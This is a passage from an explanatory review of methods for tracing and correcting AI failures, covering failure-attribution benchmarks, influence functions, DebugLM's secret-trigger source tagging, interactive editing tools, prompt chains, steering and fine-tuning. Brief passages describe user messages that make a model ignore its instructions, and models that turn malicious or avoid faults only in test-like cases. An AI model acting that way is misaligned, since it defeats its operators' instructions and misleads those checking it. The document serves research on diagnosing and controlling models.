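TRAIL tests how well LLMs can trace a failure to its source. Its 148 traces contain 841 errors in more than 20 categories, from badly formatted tool calls to invented facts. A trace consists of spans, each recording one unit of activity, such as an LLM or tool call. The strictest score, joint accuracy, counts an error only if the LLM identifies both the right span and the right category. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model Deshpande and colleagues tested in 2025, scored 11% overall.

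In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (May 2026), Madvil, Dym and colleagues reported much higher scores for a framework made by Deepchecks, the company they work for. The framework grades each span separately instead of sending the whole trace to an LLM at once. It checks, for example, whether the reasoning is sound and whether the tool call achieved its purpose. It then grades the run as a whole for problems such as repeated calls. Another LLM translates the results into TRAIL's categories.

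| Method | Research runs: right span | Research runs: span and category | Software runs: right span | Software runs: span and category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace at once | 54.6% | 18.3% | 23.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace at once | 29.2% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 in the Deepchecks framework | 82.3% | 61.6% | 86.0% | 63.8% |

Madvil and colleagues conclude that the method, rather than the model's ability, limits performance. The comparison largely supports this, since the same model did far better when it read one piece at a time. Also, 22.6% of the software traces were too long for GPT-5.4 to read in a single call. GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models, so newer ones may do better with either method.

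But the size of the gain depends on what the two accuracy scores measure. Madvil and colleagues define them as the share of flagged errors that match the experts' marks. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), which used the benchmark's official scorer, describes them as recall, the share of the experts' marks that the LLM finds. If they are recall, an LLM can score higher by flagging more spans. Only 575 of TRAIL's 1,987 spans contain an error, so flagging every span would find every location but be wrong 71% of the time. A method that grades each span separately has many chances to raise false alarms, and a developer has to check each one.

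The experts' annotations are unreliable too. In one trace, an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with invalid input. Madvil and colleagues found that the annotators had blamed the tool call at steps 4 and 5 but the LLM call that produced the input at steps 6 and 7, although the mistake was the same. An LLM that consistently attributed the error to the call that produced the input would be marked wrong at steps 4 and 5.

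TRAIL also requires a tool to find every error, including trivial ones, while a developer usually wants the one that made the run fail. Other benchmarks mark the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure, a definition given in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). For the lender's agent, this is step 3, where it opened the old policy, not step 12, where it wrote the refusal.

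Scores on this task vary widely with the method:

- On a set of failed runs called AgentErrata, an LLM that read each run in one pass found the right step 2% to 4% of the time, according to *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026). That paper's own structured method reached 28% to 31%.
- *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports the best average accuracy among the methods it compares, 34.1%. On software runs that averaged 120 steps, it found the critical step 24.4% of the time.
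- The best method in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) named the right step in 50.0% of cases and the right agent in 72.3%. Naming the agent is easier, because one agent may take many steps.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares an LLM with rules that ignore the content of a run. On TRAIL's traces, a rule that always picked the middle step was right for 10% of research runs and 3% of software runs. GPT-4o, an older model that was given each step's name, status and attributes, never picked the exact step at fault and came within two steps of it in 18% of traces.

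Part of the problem may be that some logs omit the cause of the failure. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites a benchmark on which fault-finding improved by up to 76.5% when the trace included the agents' inputs and context as well as their outputs. An LLM's list of possible causes can still save the developer time, but at these success rates the developer has to test each one.

### Rerunning the run to test a suspect

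A developer can test directly whether a step caused a failure by changing it and rerunning everything after it. Cha and colleagues point out that the number of reruns grows with every step the developer wants to test. A run of 40 steps with three possible edits to each needs 120 reruns, or 600 if the developer repeats each one five times to allow for random variation.

The researchers therefore trained a small program to predict which steps are worth rerunning. It uses 13 features that take little computation, such as how central a step is in the network of messages, and learns from reruns they have already done. On kinds of run absent from its training data, its top five picks included 93% of the steps that the reruns had ranked as most consequential, compared with 45% for five random picks.

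A step can affect the decision without being wrong. The researchers measured a step's effect by removing it, and even removing the step in which the lender's agent reads the applicant's income would change the decision. The predictor narrows the search to steps that affect the decision, but someone still has to judge which of them was wrong.

### The step and the reason for it

Finding the step where an agent went wrong can fully explain the error when the fault lies in the ordinary code around the model. For example, if the agent opened last year's policy because the search index still listed it, the developer knows the cause and can correct the index. Both bugs in the AgentStepper trial were of this kind, as was the missing write access in the VibeTrace case. The trials therefore provide little evidence about faults in the model's own choices, which finding the step may not explain.

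Suppose instead that the agent opened the right policy, which sets the limit at 45%, and refused the applicant at 42% anyway. The trace leads only to an LLM call with correct input and a wrong output. The developer can edit the input and rerun the call several times to learn which words make the refusal more or less likely. This may be enough to fix the problem, although van der Maden and colleagues found that teams often struggle to turn such results into improvements. The reruns don't show why the model responds to those words as it does, which depends partly on its training data.

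### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training record counted for slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the idea, and Koh and Liang applied it to modern machine learning in 2017. Let L(z) be the model's error on a training record z, and L(q) its error on the case q that the developer wants to explain. Then

influence of z on q = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

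- ∇L(z) lists how steeply the error on the training record rises as each weight rises. It shows which way that record pushes the weights.
- H is a table of how those slopes, averaged over all the training data, change as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the record's push into the distance the weights would move before the other records stopped them.
- ∇L(q)ᵀ converts that movement into a change in the error on the case in question. The minus sign is there because training moves weights against the slope.

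A positive result means that giving the record more weight would make the error on q worse.

In a simple example, a lender's model has a single weight w, its estimate of the chance that any borrower repays. The lender trains it on five loans, three recorded as repaid (1) and two as defaults (0), using half the squared difference between w and the recorded outcome as the error. The best w is 0.6. The branch office had mistakenly recorded one late payer as a default. The failure to explain is that the model's estimate was too low for a new borrower who did repay.

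The slope is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 for the misrecorded loan and 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for the new borrower, and H is 1. The influence is −(−0.4) × 1 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the misrecorded loan made the model's estimate for the new borrower worse. Deleting the loan reduces its weight from 0.2 to 0, which should change the error by −0.2 × 0.24 = −0.048. Retraining on the other four loans gives w = 0.75 and an actual change of −0.049, which is close to the predicted change.

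A genuine default and a wrongly recorded one have exactly the same influence on the model if their records are identical. An influence function finds the records that affected the model's output, but the lender still has to check them against the branch's files to learn which one is wrong.

Most of the computation comes from H, which has one entry for every pair of weights. A model with 8 billion weights, which is small for an LLM, would need a table of 6.4 × 10¹⁹ numbers. Researchers approximate H, but they must also compute the slopes for every training record they want to consider. The formula further assumes that training settled at a point where the error is lowest, which is often untrue of large networks. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that other researchers have scaled such methods up to LLMs, but describe them as computationally demanding, approximate and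 unstable when a model goes through several stages of training with different data and goals. They were proposing an alternative, but their concern about stages follows from the formula, which describes a single training objective.

### Matching the output against the training text

Searching the training data for the model's own words takes much less computation. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its OLMo models, finds long passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and displays the documents that contain them. It uses an index built in advance, so it can search trillions of tokens in seconds. The tool is possible only because the institute publishes the data that trained its models.

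A match proves that the passage was in the training data, which is useful if a developer suspects that a model has copied something. The model may still have learned the passage from another document, since a common sentence may occur in thousands. A search for exact words also misses paraphrases, and the lender's wrong refusal may be just the word "refuse", which is too common to trace to a source.

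Mo and colleagues tested how well text matching handles an easier task, identifying which of five training datasets an answer belongs with. ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words in common, identified the right dataset about 94% of the time. BM25, which counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, did so about 58% of the time. When the researchers turned one dataset's questions into multiple choice and allowed only a letter as the answer, the accuracy of the matching methods fell to almost zero.

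### A model trained to name its sources

DebugLM trains the model itself to output the source. It gives each training dataset a tag and trains the model on two versions of every example. One is the ordinary question and answer, and the other adds a secret trigger before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. The training error is the error on the ordinary version plus a chosen multiple of the error on the tagged one. After training, the model answers normally unless a developer adds the trigger, which makes it put a tag after its answer.

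Mo and colleagues tried this on two models with 8 billion weights. The five datasets covered invented authors, medical advice, common misconceptions, harmful requests and hazardous scientific knowledge. The models learned the hazardous knowledge in a separate stage by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them. On new questions from the same datasets, the models gave the right tag about 96% of the time. They also did well when they could answer only with a letter, and they gave the right tag for all 576 reworded questions about the invented authors.

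These results show that an LLM can learn to attach reliable source labels, but not that the label identifies what caused the answer. The test counted a label as right if it named the dataset that the question came from. Those datasets differ so much in subject that a model could label a question as medical without any information about its own training. A much smaller LLM trained only to sort the text into datasets was slightly more accurate, at about 98%.

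Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. They trained models on separately tagged facts, then asked questions that needed two of the facts together. Tracing succeeded more than 99% of the time, but the models answered correctly at most 30% of the time. The models could evidently recognise the topics without being able to combine the facts. The scoring was also lenient, because a trace counted as successful if both correct tags appeared anywhere in ten attempts, even if other tags appeared too.

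Developers can also use the tags to block a dataset they discover is bad, without retraining the model. If they put the dataset's tag and the trigger before a prompt, the model refuses questions related to that dataset. In the tests, it did so nearly every time and almost never refused questions related to other datasets. The model doesn't produce a corrected answer, however.

The lender's mislabelled records would be a harder test than any of these, because they describe the same kinds of applicants as the other branches' records and differ only in being wrong. Their subject matter would not reveal their source. Researchers could plant such errors in one of two similar datasets, check whether the model identifies that dataset when it makes the resulting mistake, and retrain without the dataset to see whether the mistake disappears. DebugLM also has to be part of the training from the start,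 as Mo and colleagues point out, so a developer who rents a finished model can use it only if the supplier built it in.

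## Trials of tools that let people change a model's behaviour

Once the lender's developer knows why the system refused the applicant at 42%, they still have to correct the refusal, ideally without changing the decision on anyone else. Developers can change the examples a model learns from, its parameters, the instructions it receives or its internal values while it runs. Trials of tools for making these changes have usually measured whether behaviour improved overall. Far fewer have checked whether everything else stayed the same, which controllability also requires.

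### Correcting the answer and correcting the reason

In ordinary machine learning, subject experts hand over their data and wait for specialists to build the next version of the model. Interactive machine learning shortens this to a loop in which a person corrects some of the model's predictions, the model retrains at once, and the person sees the new predictions. According to *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015), Fails and Olsen popularised the term "interactive machine learning" in 2003 with a tool for dividing images into parts.

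When a user corrects a model's answer, the correction doesn't include the reason the answer was wrong. Kulesza and colleagues imagine an engineer who files a colleague's message about hockey under "sports" and has to hope that the program learns from the topic rather than the sender. If the lender's developer relabels the applicant at 42% as a good borrower, the model may likewise start to favour people with the same postcode.

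Their remedy is explanatory debugging, in which the program shows the grounds for each prediction and the user corrects those grounds directly. They built it into EluciDebug, which looked like an email program and sorted messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. It estimated how likely a word was to occur in each folder with a simple formula:

probability of a word = (p + F) / (sum of all p + sum of all F)

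F is how often the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and p is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1. Each word appeared on screen with a bar for each folder. Users could drag a bar upwards to raise p, and could also add or remove words.

Suppose the program uses ten words, each with a p of 1. Together they occur 90 times in the hockey messages, and "goalie" accounts for 4 of the 90. The probability of "goalie" in the hockey folder is then (1 + 4) / (10 + 90), or 5%. If a user raises its p to 11, the probability becomes 15/110, about 14%. But the larger denominator also lowers the probability of each of the other nine words in that folder by about 9%, so they become slightly weaker evidence for hockey. Even in this simple case, one edit affects other behaviour, though anyone can calculate by how much. EluciDebug also put a grey background behind every message whose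 predicted folder had just changed, and let users undo any number of changes.

Stumpf's *Making Human-Centred Machine Intelligence Intelligible* reproduces an account of pilot tests in which a program combined the weight a user gave a word with its own. Users found this frustrating because the program seemed to have ignored their change. One of Kulesza and colleagues' design principles is therefore to honour every correction.

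Researchers tested EluciDebug on 77 people with little or no programming experience. The program started with ten labelled messages, and everyone had 30 minutes to make it as accurate as possible. One group could only label messages, while the other could also see and edit the words. The table gives accuracy as F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the program's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

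| Average result | Labels only (37 people) | Labels and word edits (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Understanding of the program, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| F1 with the program's own short list of words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Each action by the people who could edit words improved the short-list classifier about twice as much as each action by the labelling group. But the program limited the labelling group to ten words, while the editors added about 34 and removed 8, ending with about 36. Kulesza and colleagues had found beforehand that increasing the list from 10 to 50 words made no difference. The last row suggests that the length did matter once people had labelled many messages, so part of the editors' advantage probably came from their longer lists.

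Giving the model reasons seems to work best when examples are scarce, and plain labelling when they are plentiful and correct. The lender has plenty of examples, but some from one branch are wrong, so a developer who knows what the model should ignore can give it information that more labels of the same kind would not. Kulesza and colleagues reported accuracy over all the messages, which does not show how often an edit made a correct prediction wrong.

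### Do transparency and control need each other?

HCI researchers often pair transparency with control, arguing that people become frustrated if they can see how a system works but cannot change it, and that they cannot control it well unless they can see how it works. EluciDebug's success is consistent with both claims but does not establish either, because the same group received both the explanations and the means to correct them.

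In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues varied explanations and feedback independently in two experiments, each with 180 online workers. Participants judged whether a classifier for hockey and baseball emails was good enough to sort their boss's inbox. Half saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction. Within each half, a third could give no feedback, a third could confirm or correct the label, and a third could name the words that should matter.

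The first experiment used a weak classifier, right about 76% of the time. Explanations increased frustration and feedback reduced it. The researchers found no significant sign that explanations increased frustration more among people who couldn't give feedback, as would be expected if explanations were frustrating mainly because people couldn't respond to them. In their comments, participants mostly blamed the classifier's poor quality, which the highlighted words exposed. In the second experiment, with a classifier that was right about 94% of the time, neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected frustration. It seems that seeing a classifier's faults frustrates people and that being able to respond partly relieves this.

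The trials gave less support to the claim that control needs transparency. After the first experiment, Smith-Renner and colleagues applied each participant's feedback to the weak classifier. Labels raised its accuracy to 83.6% and suggested words raised it to 86.2%, but people who had seen explanations improved it by almost exactly the same amount as people who had not. This may be because most people already know which words relate to hockey. A loan officer who has never seen which columns a model uses would know less about which suggestions might help. In the second experiment, however, people who had to suggest words without seeing an explanation trusted the classifier less than people who neither suggested words nor saw an explanation.

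The feedback had no effect while participants were working, so they could not complete Norman's loop by seeing whether a correction had succeeded. Many participants also misjudged what would change. Among those who could not give feedback on the weak classifier, 53% expected it to correctly classify an email it had previously misclassified, although it had received nothing to learn from.

### Redrawing a curve by hand

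A GAM offers more exact control because each input has its own curve, which people can redraw with the right tool. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents one such tool, GAM Changer. The user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, replace it with a straight line, delete its effect or make it only rise or only fall. For the last of these, the program calculates the smallest change needed.

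A developer who wants to remove an input's effect has to choose between setting its curve to zero, which leaves the rest of the model unchanged, and retraining without it, which lets the rest of the model adjust. In the lender's two-input model, retraining without savings raised the weight on income from 1 to 1.8. If the developer instead sets the savings curve to zero by hand, that weight stays at 1, but the model fails to explain 28% of the variation in the true score (1 out of 3.6), compared with 10% after retraining.

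Wang and colleagues' most useful example is a model that predicts the risk of dying from pneumonia. The risk it attributed to age dropped sharply above 100, to about the level for people 30 years younger. Physicians feared that hospitals using the model would deny the oldest patients care, so the team raised the model's risk for them to that of slightly younger patients. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, or two patients in the sample of 5,000. But the edit affected only 28 patients, and the model misclassified two more of them (7%) than before.

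The tool showed both figures because it recalculates accuracy for everyone, for the people in the edited region and for any chosen group, such as women. It also lists the inputs on which the affected people differ most from everyone else. Here they were disproportionately women, who live longer on average. Users can undo any edit and attach a reason to it, and they must review every edit before saving the model. MYCIN's rules had no place for such reasons. Of all the tools in these trials, GAM Changer comes closest to measuring whether one behaviour changed while the rest stayed the same.

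Accuracy alone cannot show whether an edit was right. The physician editing a similar model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, accepted more false alarms because missing a sick child would be worse. Wang and colleagues point out that the same kind of edit could be a mistake in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

They also gave the tool to seven data scientists who already used GAMs at work, four of them in finance. In sessions of about an hour, participants edited a model that predicted whether people would repay a loan. They rated the tool 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use, and all seven gave it the top rating for enjoyment. The study had no comparison tool. The researchers recruited participants through the web page of a GAM library, so the participants probably already liked this kind of model. The ratings also don't show whether anyone's edits improved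 the loan model.

In the loan model, the estimated chance of repayment rose as debt went from 0% to 3% of income, levelled off, then fell from 8% onwards. Five of the seven participants thought the initial rise made sense, since people with no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of them removed it anyway. One wanted a steady relationship and said that other inputs would account for inexperience, while the other did not want to punish people for having no debt. A third kept the rise, and a fourth wanted to ask finance experts before changing anything.

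GAM Changer lets people edit a model precisely, but it doesn't determine which edits are correct. One participant worried that anyone could now add whatever relationship they wanted to a model, and another thought it more objective to retrain until the model learned the expected pattern. Wang and colleagues concede that their safeguards can't stop users from introducing bias or manipulating predictions. But people already do this in less visible ways. Participants described dropping inputs whose curves looked wrong, or training several models and choosing one with the expected trends. GAM Changer at least records what users change.

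### When more controls mean more work

Most generative models have no curves to edit, so designers often provide sliders. Each slider moves the model's internal values in one direction, which may not match anything a person would recognise. In a model of faces, one slider might change hairstyle and skin tone together, which is another case of entanglement.

Calero Valdez and colleagues worried that many sliders could overburden people. Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) had measured this in *GANSlider*, with an online experiment in which 138 people used sliders to turn one computer-generated face into another. Each person did this with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 sliders, once with plain sliders and once with "filmstrip" sliders, which showed five small previews of the results at different positions.

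With each extra slider, people took about 19% more actions, switched between sliders 27% more and needed 23 more seconds. They also found the task more demanding and matched the face less accurately. With the previews, people took fewer actions and were less likely to overshoot, but they were not significantly faster or more accurate. Dang and colleagues attribute this partly to the time people spent looking at the previews. They recommend showing at most three to five sliders at once.

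The experiment probably overstates how much extra sliders hinder people. The target face differed from the starting face in as many directions as there were sliders, so people with more sliders also had more to change. A developer who needs to adjust only one thing might not be slowed much by nine unused sliders. People also always did the tasks in order from fewest sliders to most, so tiredness could have made the last ones seem harder, though practice would have made them easier.

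Part of the problem was that people didn't know what the sliders did. Those with plain sliders began by trying them one after another, which at first took them further from the target. When Dang and colleagues asked for improvements, people most often requested labels. Labels would help the lender's staff too, but only if each setting did one thing. A slider marked "strictness" that also made the letters ruder would mislead people more than an unmarked one. Dang and colleagues measured how close people came to the whole target face, not whether moving a slider to fix the hair spoiled something else.

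### Splitting one prompt into steps

*AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022) divides a task into steps, each with its own prompt, and passes the output of one step to the next. The developer can read and edit the text between steps. This may let developers separate behaviours that they can't separate inside the model.

The lender's task could be a chain of three:

1. Extract the applicant's income and repayments from the documents.
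2. Compare them with the policy and decide.
3. Write the letter.

If the letters are too curt, the developer can reword the third prompt without changing the decisions, because the step that makes them never receives that prompt. In one long prompt, the same edit might change a decision. A change to the first prompt can still alter every later step, and errors can build up from step to step, as they do in an agent's run. Ordinary code could do the second step instead, which would make the debt limit a written rule again.

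Wu and colleagues tested chains on 20 employees of a large software company, none of them machine learning specialists. Participants either rewrote harsh feedback as a friendly review or made language flashcards for a trip to Paris. Each did the task once with a ready-made chain and once in a plain text box with the same model behind it. They rated their control at 6.2 out of 7 with the chain and 4.5 with the text box. Two judges who did not know which tool had produced each result preferred the chain's results 85% and 80% of the time.

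In the logs, 51% of runs with the text box repeated the previous run without any edit, in the hope of a better answer, compared with 36% in the chain. Participants using the chain also more often refined what the model had written instead of deleting it. One person who tried to reproduce the chain in the text box ended up with a long, tangled prompt and was "very nervous to edit anything". Others liked that they could settle on a good intermediate result before working on the next step.

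These findings about isolation are impressions, because the researchers did not measure how much of the output changed after each edit. Four participants had trouble seeing how a change in the middle of a chain would affect the final result, and nine found chains more complex, with more to learn. The researchers had designed each chain to suit its task, so the trial does not show whether people would do as well with a chain they had to design themselves.

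The quality gains were achieved in 2022 with LaMDA, an early Google LLM, and matter less now that current models can do both tasks in one call. The argument for separating steps is less dated, because it depends on what each call receives, not on how capable the model is. The argument is weaker for agents, which choose their own steps, so a developer who wants this protection has to fix the order in advance or use a debugger that can pause the run.

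### Growing the tests with the prompt

Even a well-separated prompt can change more of a model's behaviour than its writer intended, and the only way to find out is to run it on other cases. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* presents a tool that builds this check into prompt editing. The tool generates inputs that the current prompt is likely to handle badly. When the user marks an answer as wrong and gives a reason, the tool generates three similar inputs to test whether the reason applies more widely. It then suggests a revised prompt, runs it on every case collected so far, and shows the old and new answers side by side. Another LLM provisionally marks each new answer, using the user's earlier marks as examples, and the user can overrule it.

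The lender's first case might be a wrongly refused applicant whose partner also has a salary. The developer would write that household income counts, label three similar applications and accept a new line in the prompt. The rerun would then show whether the new line also changed other decisions, such as the one on an applicant who lives with a parent.

Sixteen university students who had studied AI wrote prompts for moderating online comments, using both the full tool and a version without the generated cases and suggestions. They had up to ten minutes with each. They then labelled 20 real comments that neither version had shown them. The model's decisions matched their labels better with the full tool, with an average F1 of 0.69 against 0.56. The students also built larger test sets with the full tool, averaging 14 cases against 8.

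A larger set of cases catches more side effects, but 14 is still few. If a new line in the prompt spoils 5% of decisions, a random set of 14 cases has about a 51% chance of including at least one spoiled decision, and a set of 8 about 34%. A 95% chance would take 59 random cases. The real chance for the 14 may be lower, because many of them were variations on the same failure.

The researchers also counted how many of the 20 decisions differed between the starting prompt and each participant's final one. The average was 4.25 with the full tool and 3.25 without it, not a significant difference. The count includes both wanted and unwanted changes, so it can't show whether the decisions participants wanted to keep stayed the same, though the higher F1 suggests that the changes were improvements on balance.

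In a simulation, fixing a few failures brought the prompt only part of the way to the intended policy. The researchers replaced the users with fixed policies on which comments were acceptable, such as a ban on any insult, and ran eight rounds of correction. Accuracy on real comments rose from 41% to 52% after one round and then slowly to 59%. Random guessing would score 50% on these yes-or-no decisions. The researchers suggest that the remaining errors lay close to the boundaries of the policies, and the model was one of Google's lighter ones, so a stronger model might do better.

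### Changing values inside the model

Developers who have a model's weights can also steer it by adding a feature's direction to the internal values of a layer while the model runs. Steering replaces the layer's values h with h + αv, where v is the feature's direction. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it.

Editing one concept can change another when their directions overlap, as in the toy network that stores three concepts in two units. To make the model ignore farm income, a developer might subtract that concept's direction, (1, 0), from every applicant's values. For an applicant with only farm income, the farm-income reading drops from 1 to 0. But an applicant with only student debt goes from (−0.5, 0.87) to (−1.5, 0.87), which raises the student-debt reading from 1 to 1.5, so the model treats that person as more indebted. Subtracting the direction only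 where the farm-income reading is positive would avoid this error, but a real layer has far more overlapping directions.

Anthropic found such side effects in a real model in 2024. When its researchers strengthened a feature that seemed to concern awareness of gender bias, the model's answers to questions about age also became more biased. Moderate steering did little damage to the model's general abilities, but stronger steering reduced them.

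AxBench, a benchmark that researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere published in 2025, compared steering with prompting on 500 concepts and two of Google's open Gemma models. An LLM gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0. An answer that scored 2, 1 and 1 would get 3 / (1/2 + 1 + 1), or 1.2. Prompting did best overall, followed by further training. Steering with features from the automatically learned lists did far worse.

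The harmonic mean penalises steering that forces a concept into an answer and ruins the rest of it, so AxBench measures one kind of side effect. It doesn't measure how steering affects requests unrelated to the concept, which the lender would most need to know.

Later work narrowed the gap. In 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found that many features respond to a concept in the input without influencing the output, and that leaving those out made steering two to three times as effective. Some of AxBench's makers developed a better way of training steering directions, which came closer to prompting and held up against user messages that got the model to ignore its prompted instructions. The lender might use steering for this reason, since applicants write part of what its agent reads. For most other purposes a prompt is easier to write, read and undo, and a developer who rents a model can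 use prompting but not steering.

### Training the model further

Further training continues the original process on new examples, so it changes the weights that every other behaviour depends on, and how far the effects spread is hard to predict. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas also cut the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases resembling the test improved the score but not the results of separate audits of behaviour. In December, the company's interpretability team wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

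Wide carry-over is useful when the developer wants a general change, but when the developer wants to correct one behaviour, it is a side effect and can be harmful. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model trained only to write insecure code also began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. When a change carries over narrowly, a developer may believe that a fault is gone although the model has only learned to avoid it in situations like the training examples.

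If the lender trains its model on 200 corrected refusals, a test on similar applications will not reveal whether the change is too narrow or too wide. The developer could check whether it is too narrow by putting the same debts into a differently worded application. To check whether it is too wide, the developer could rerun old applications with no debt, along with letters and other tasks that were not part of the complaint.
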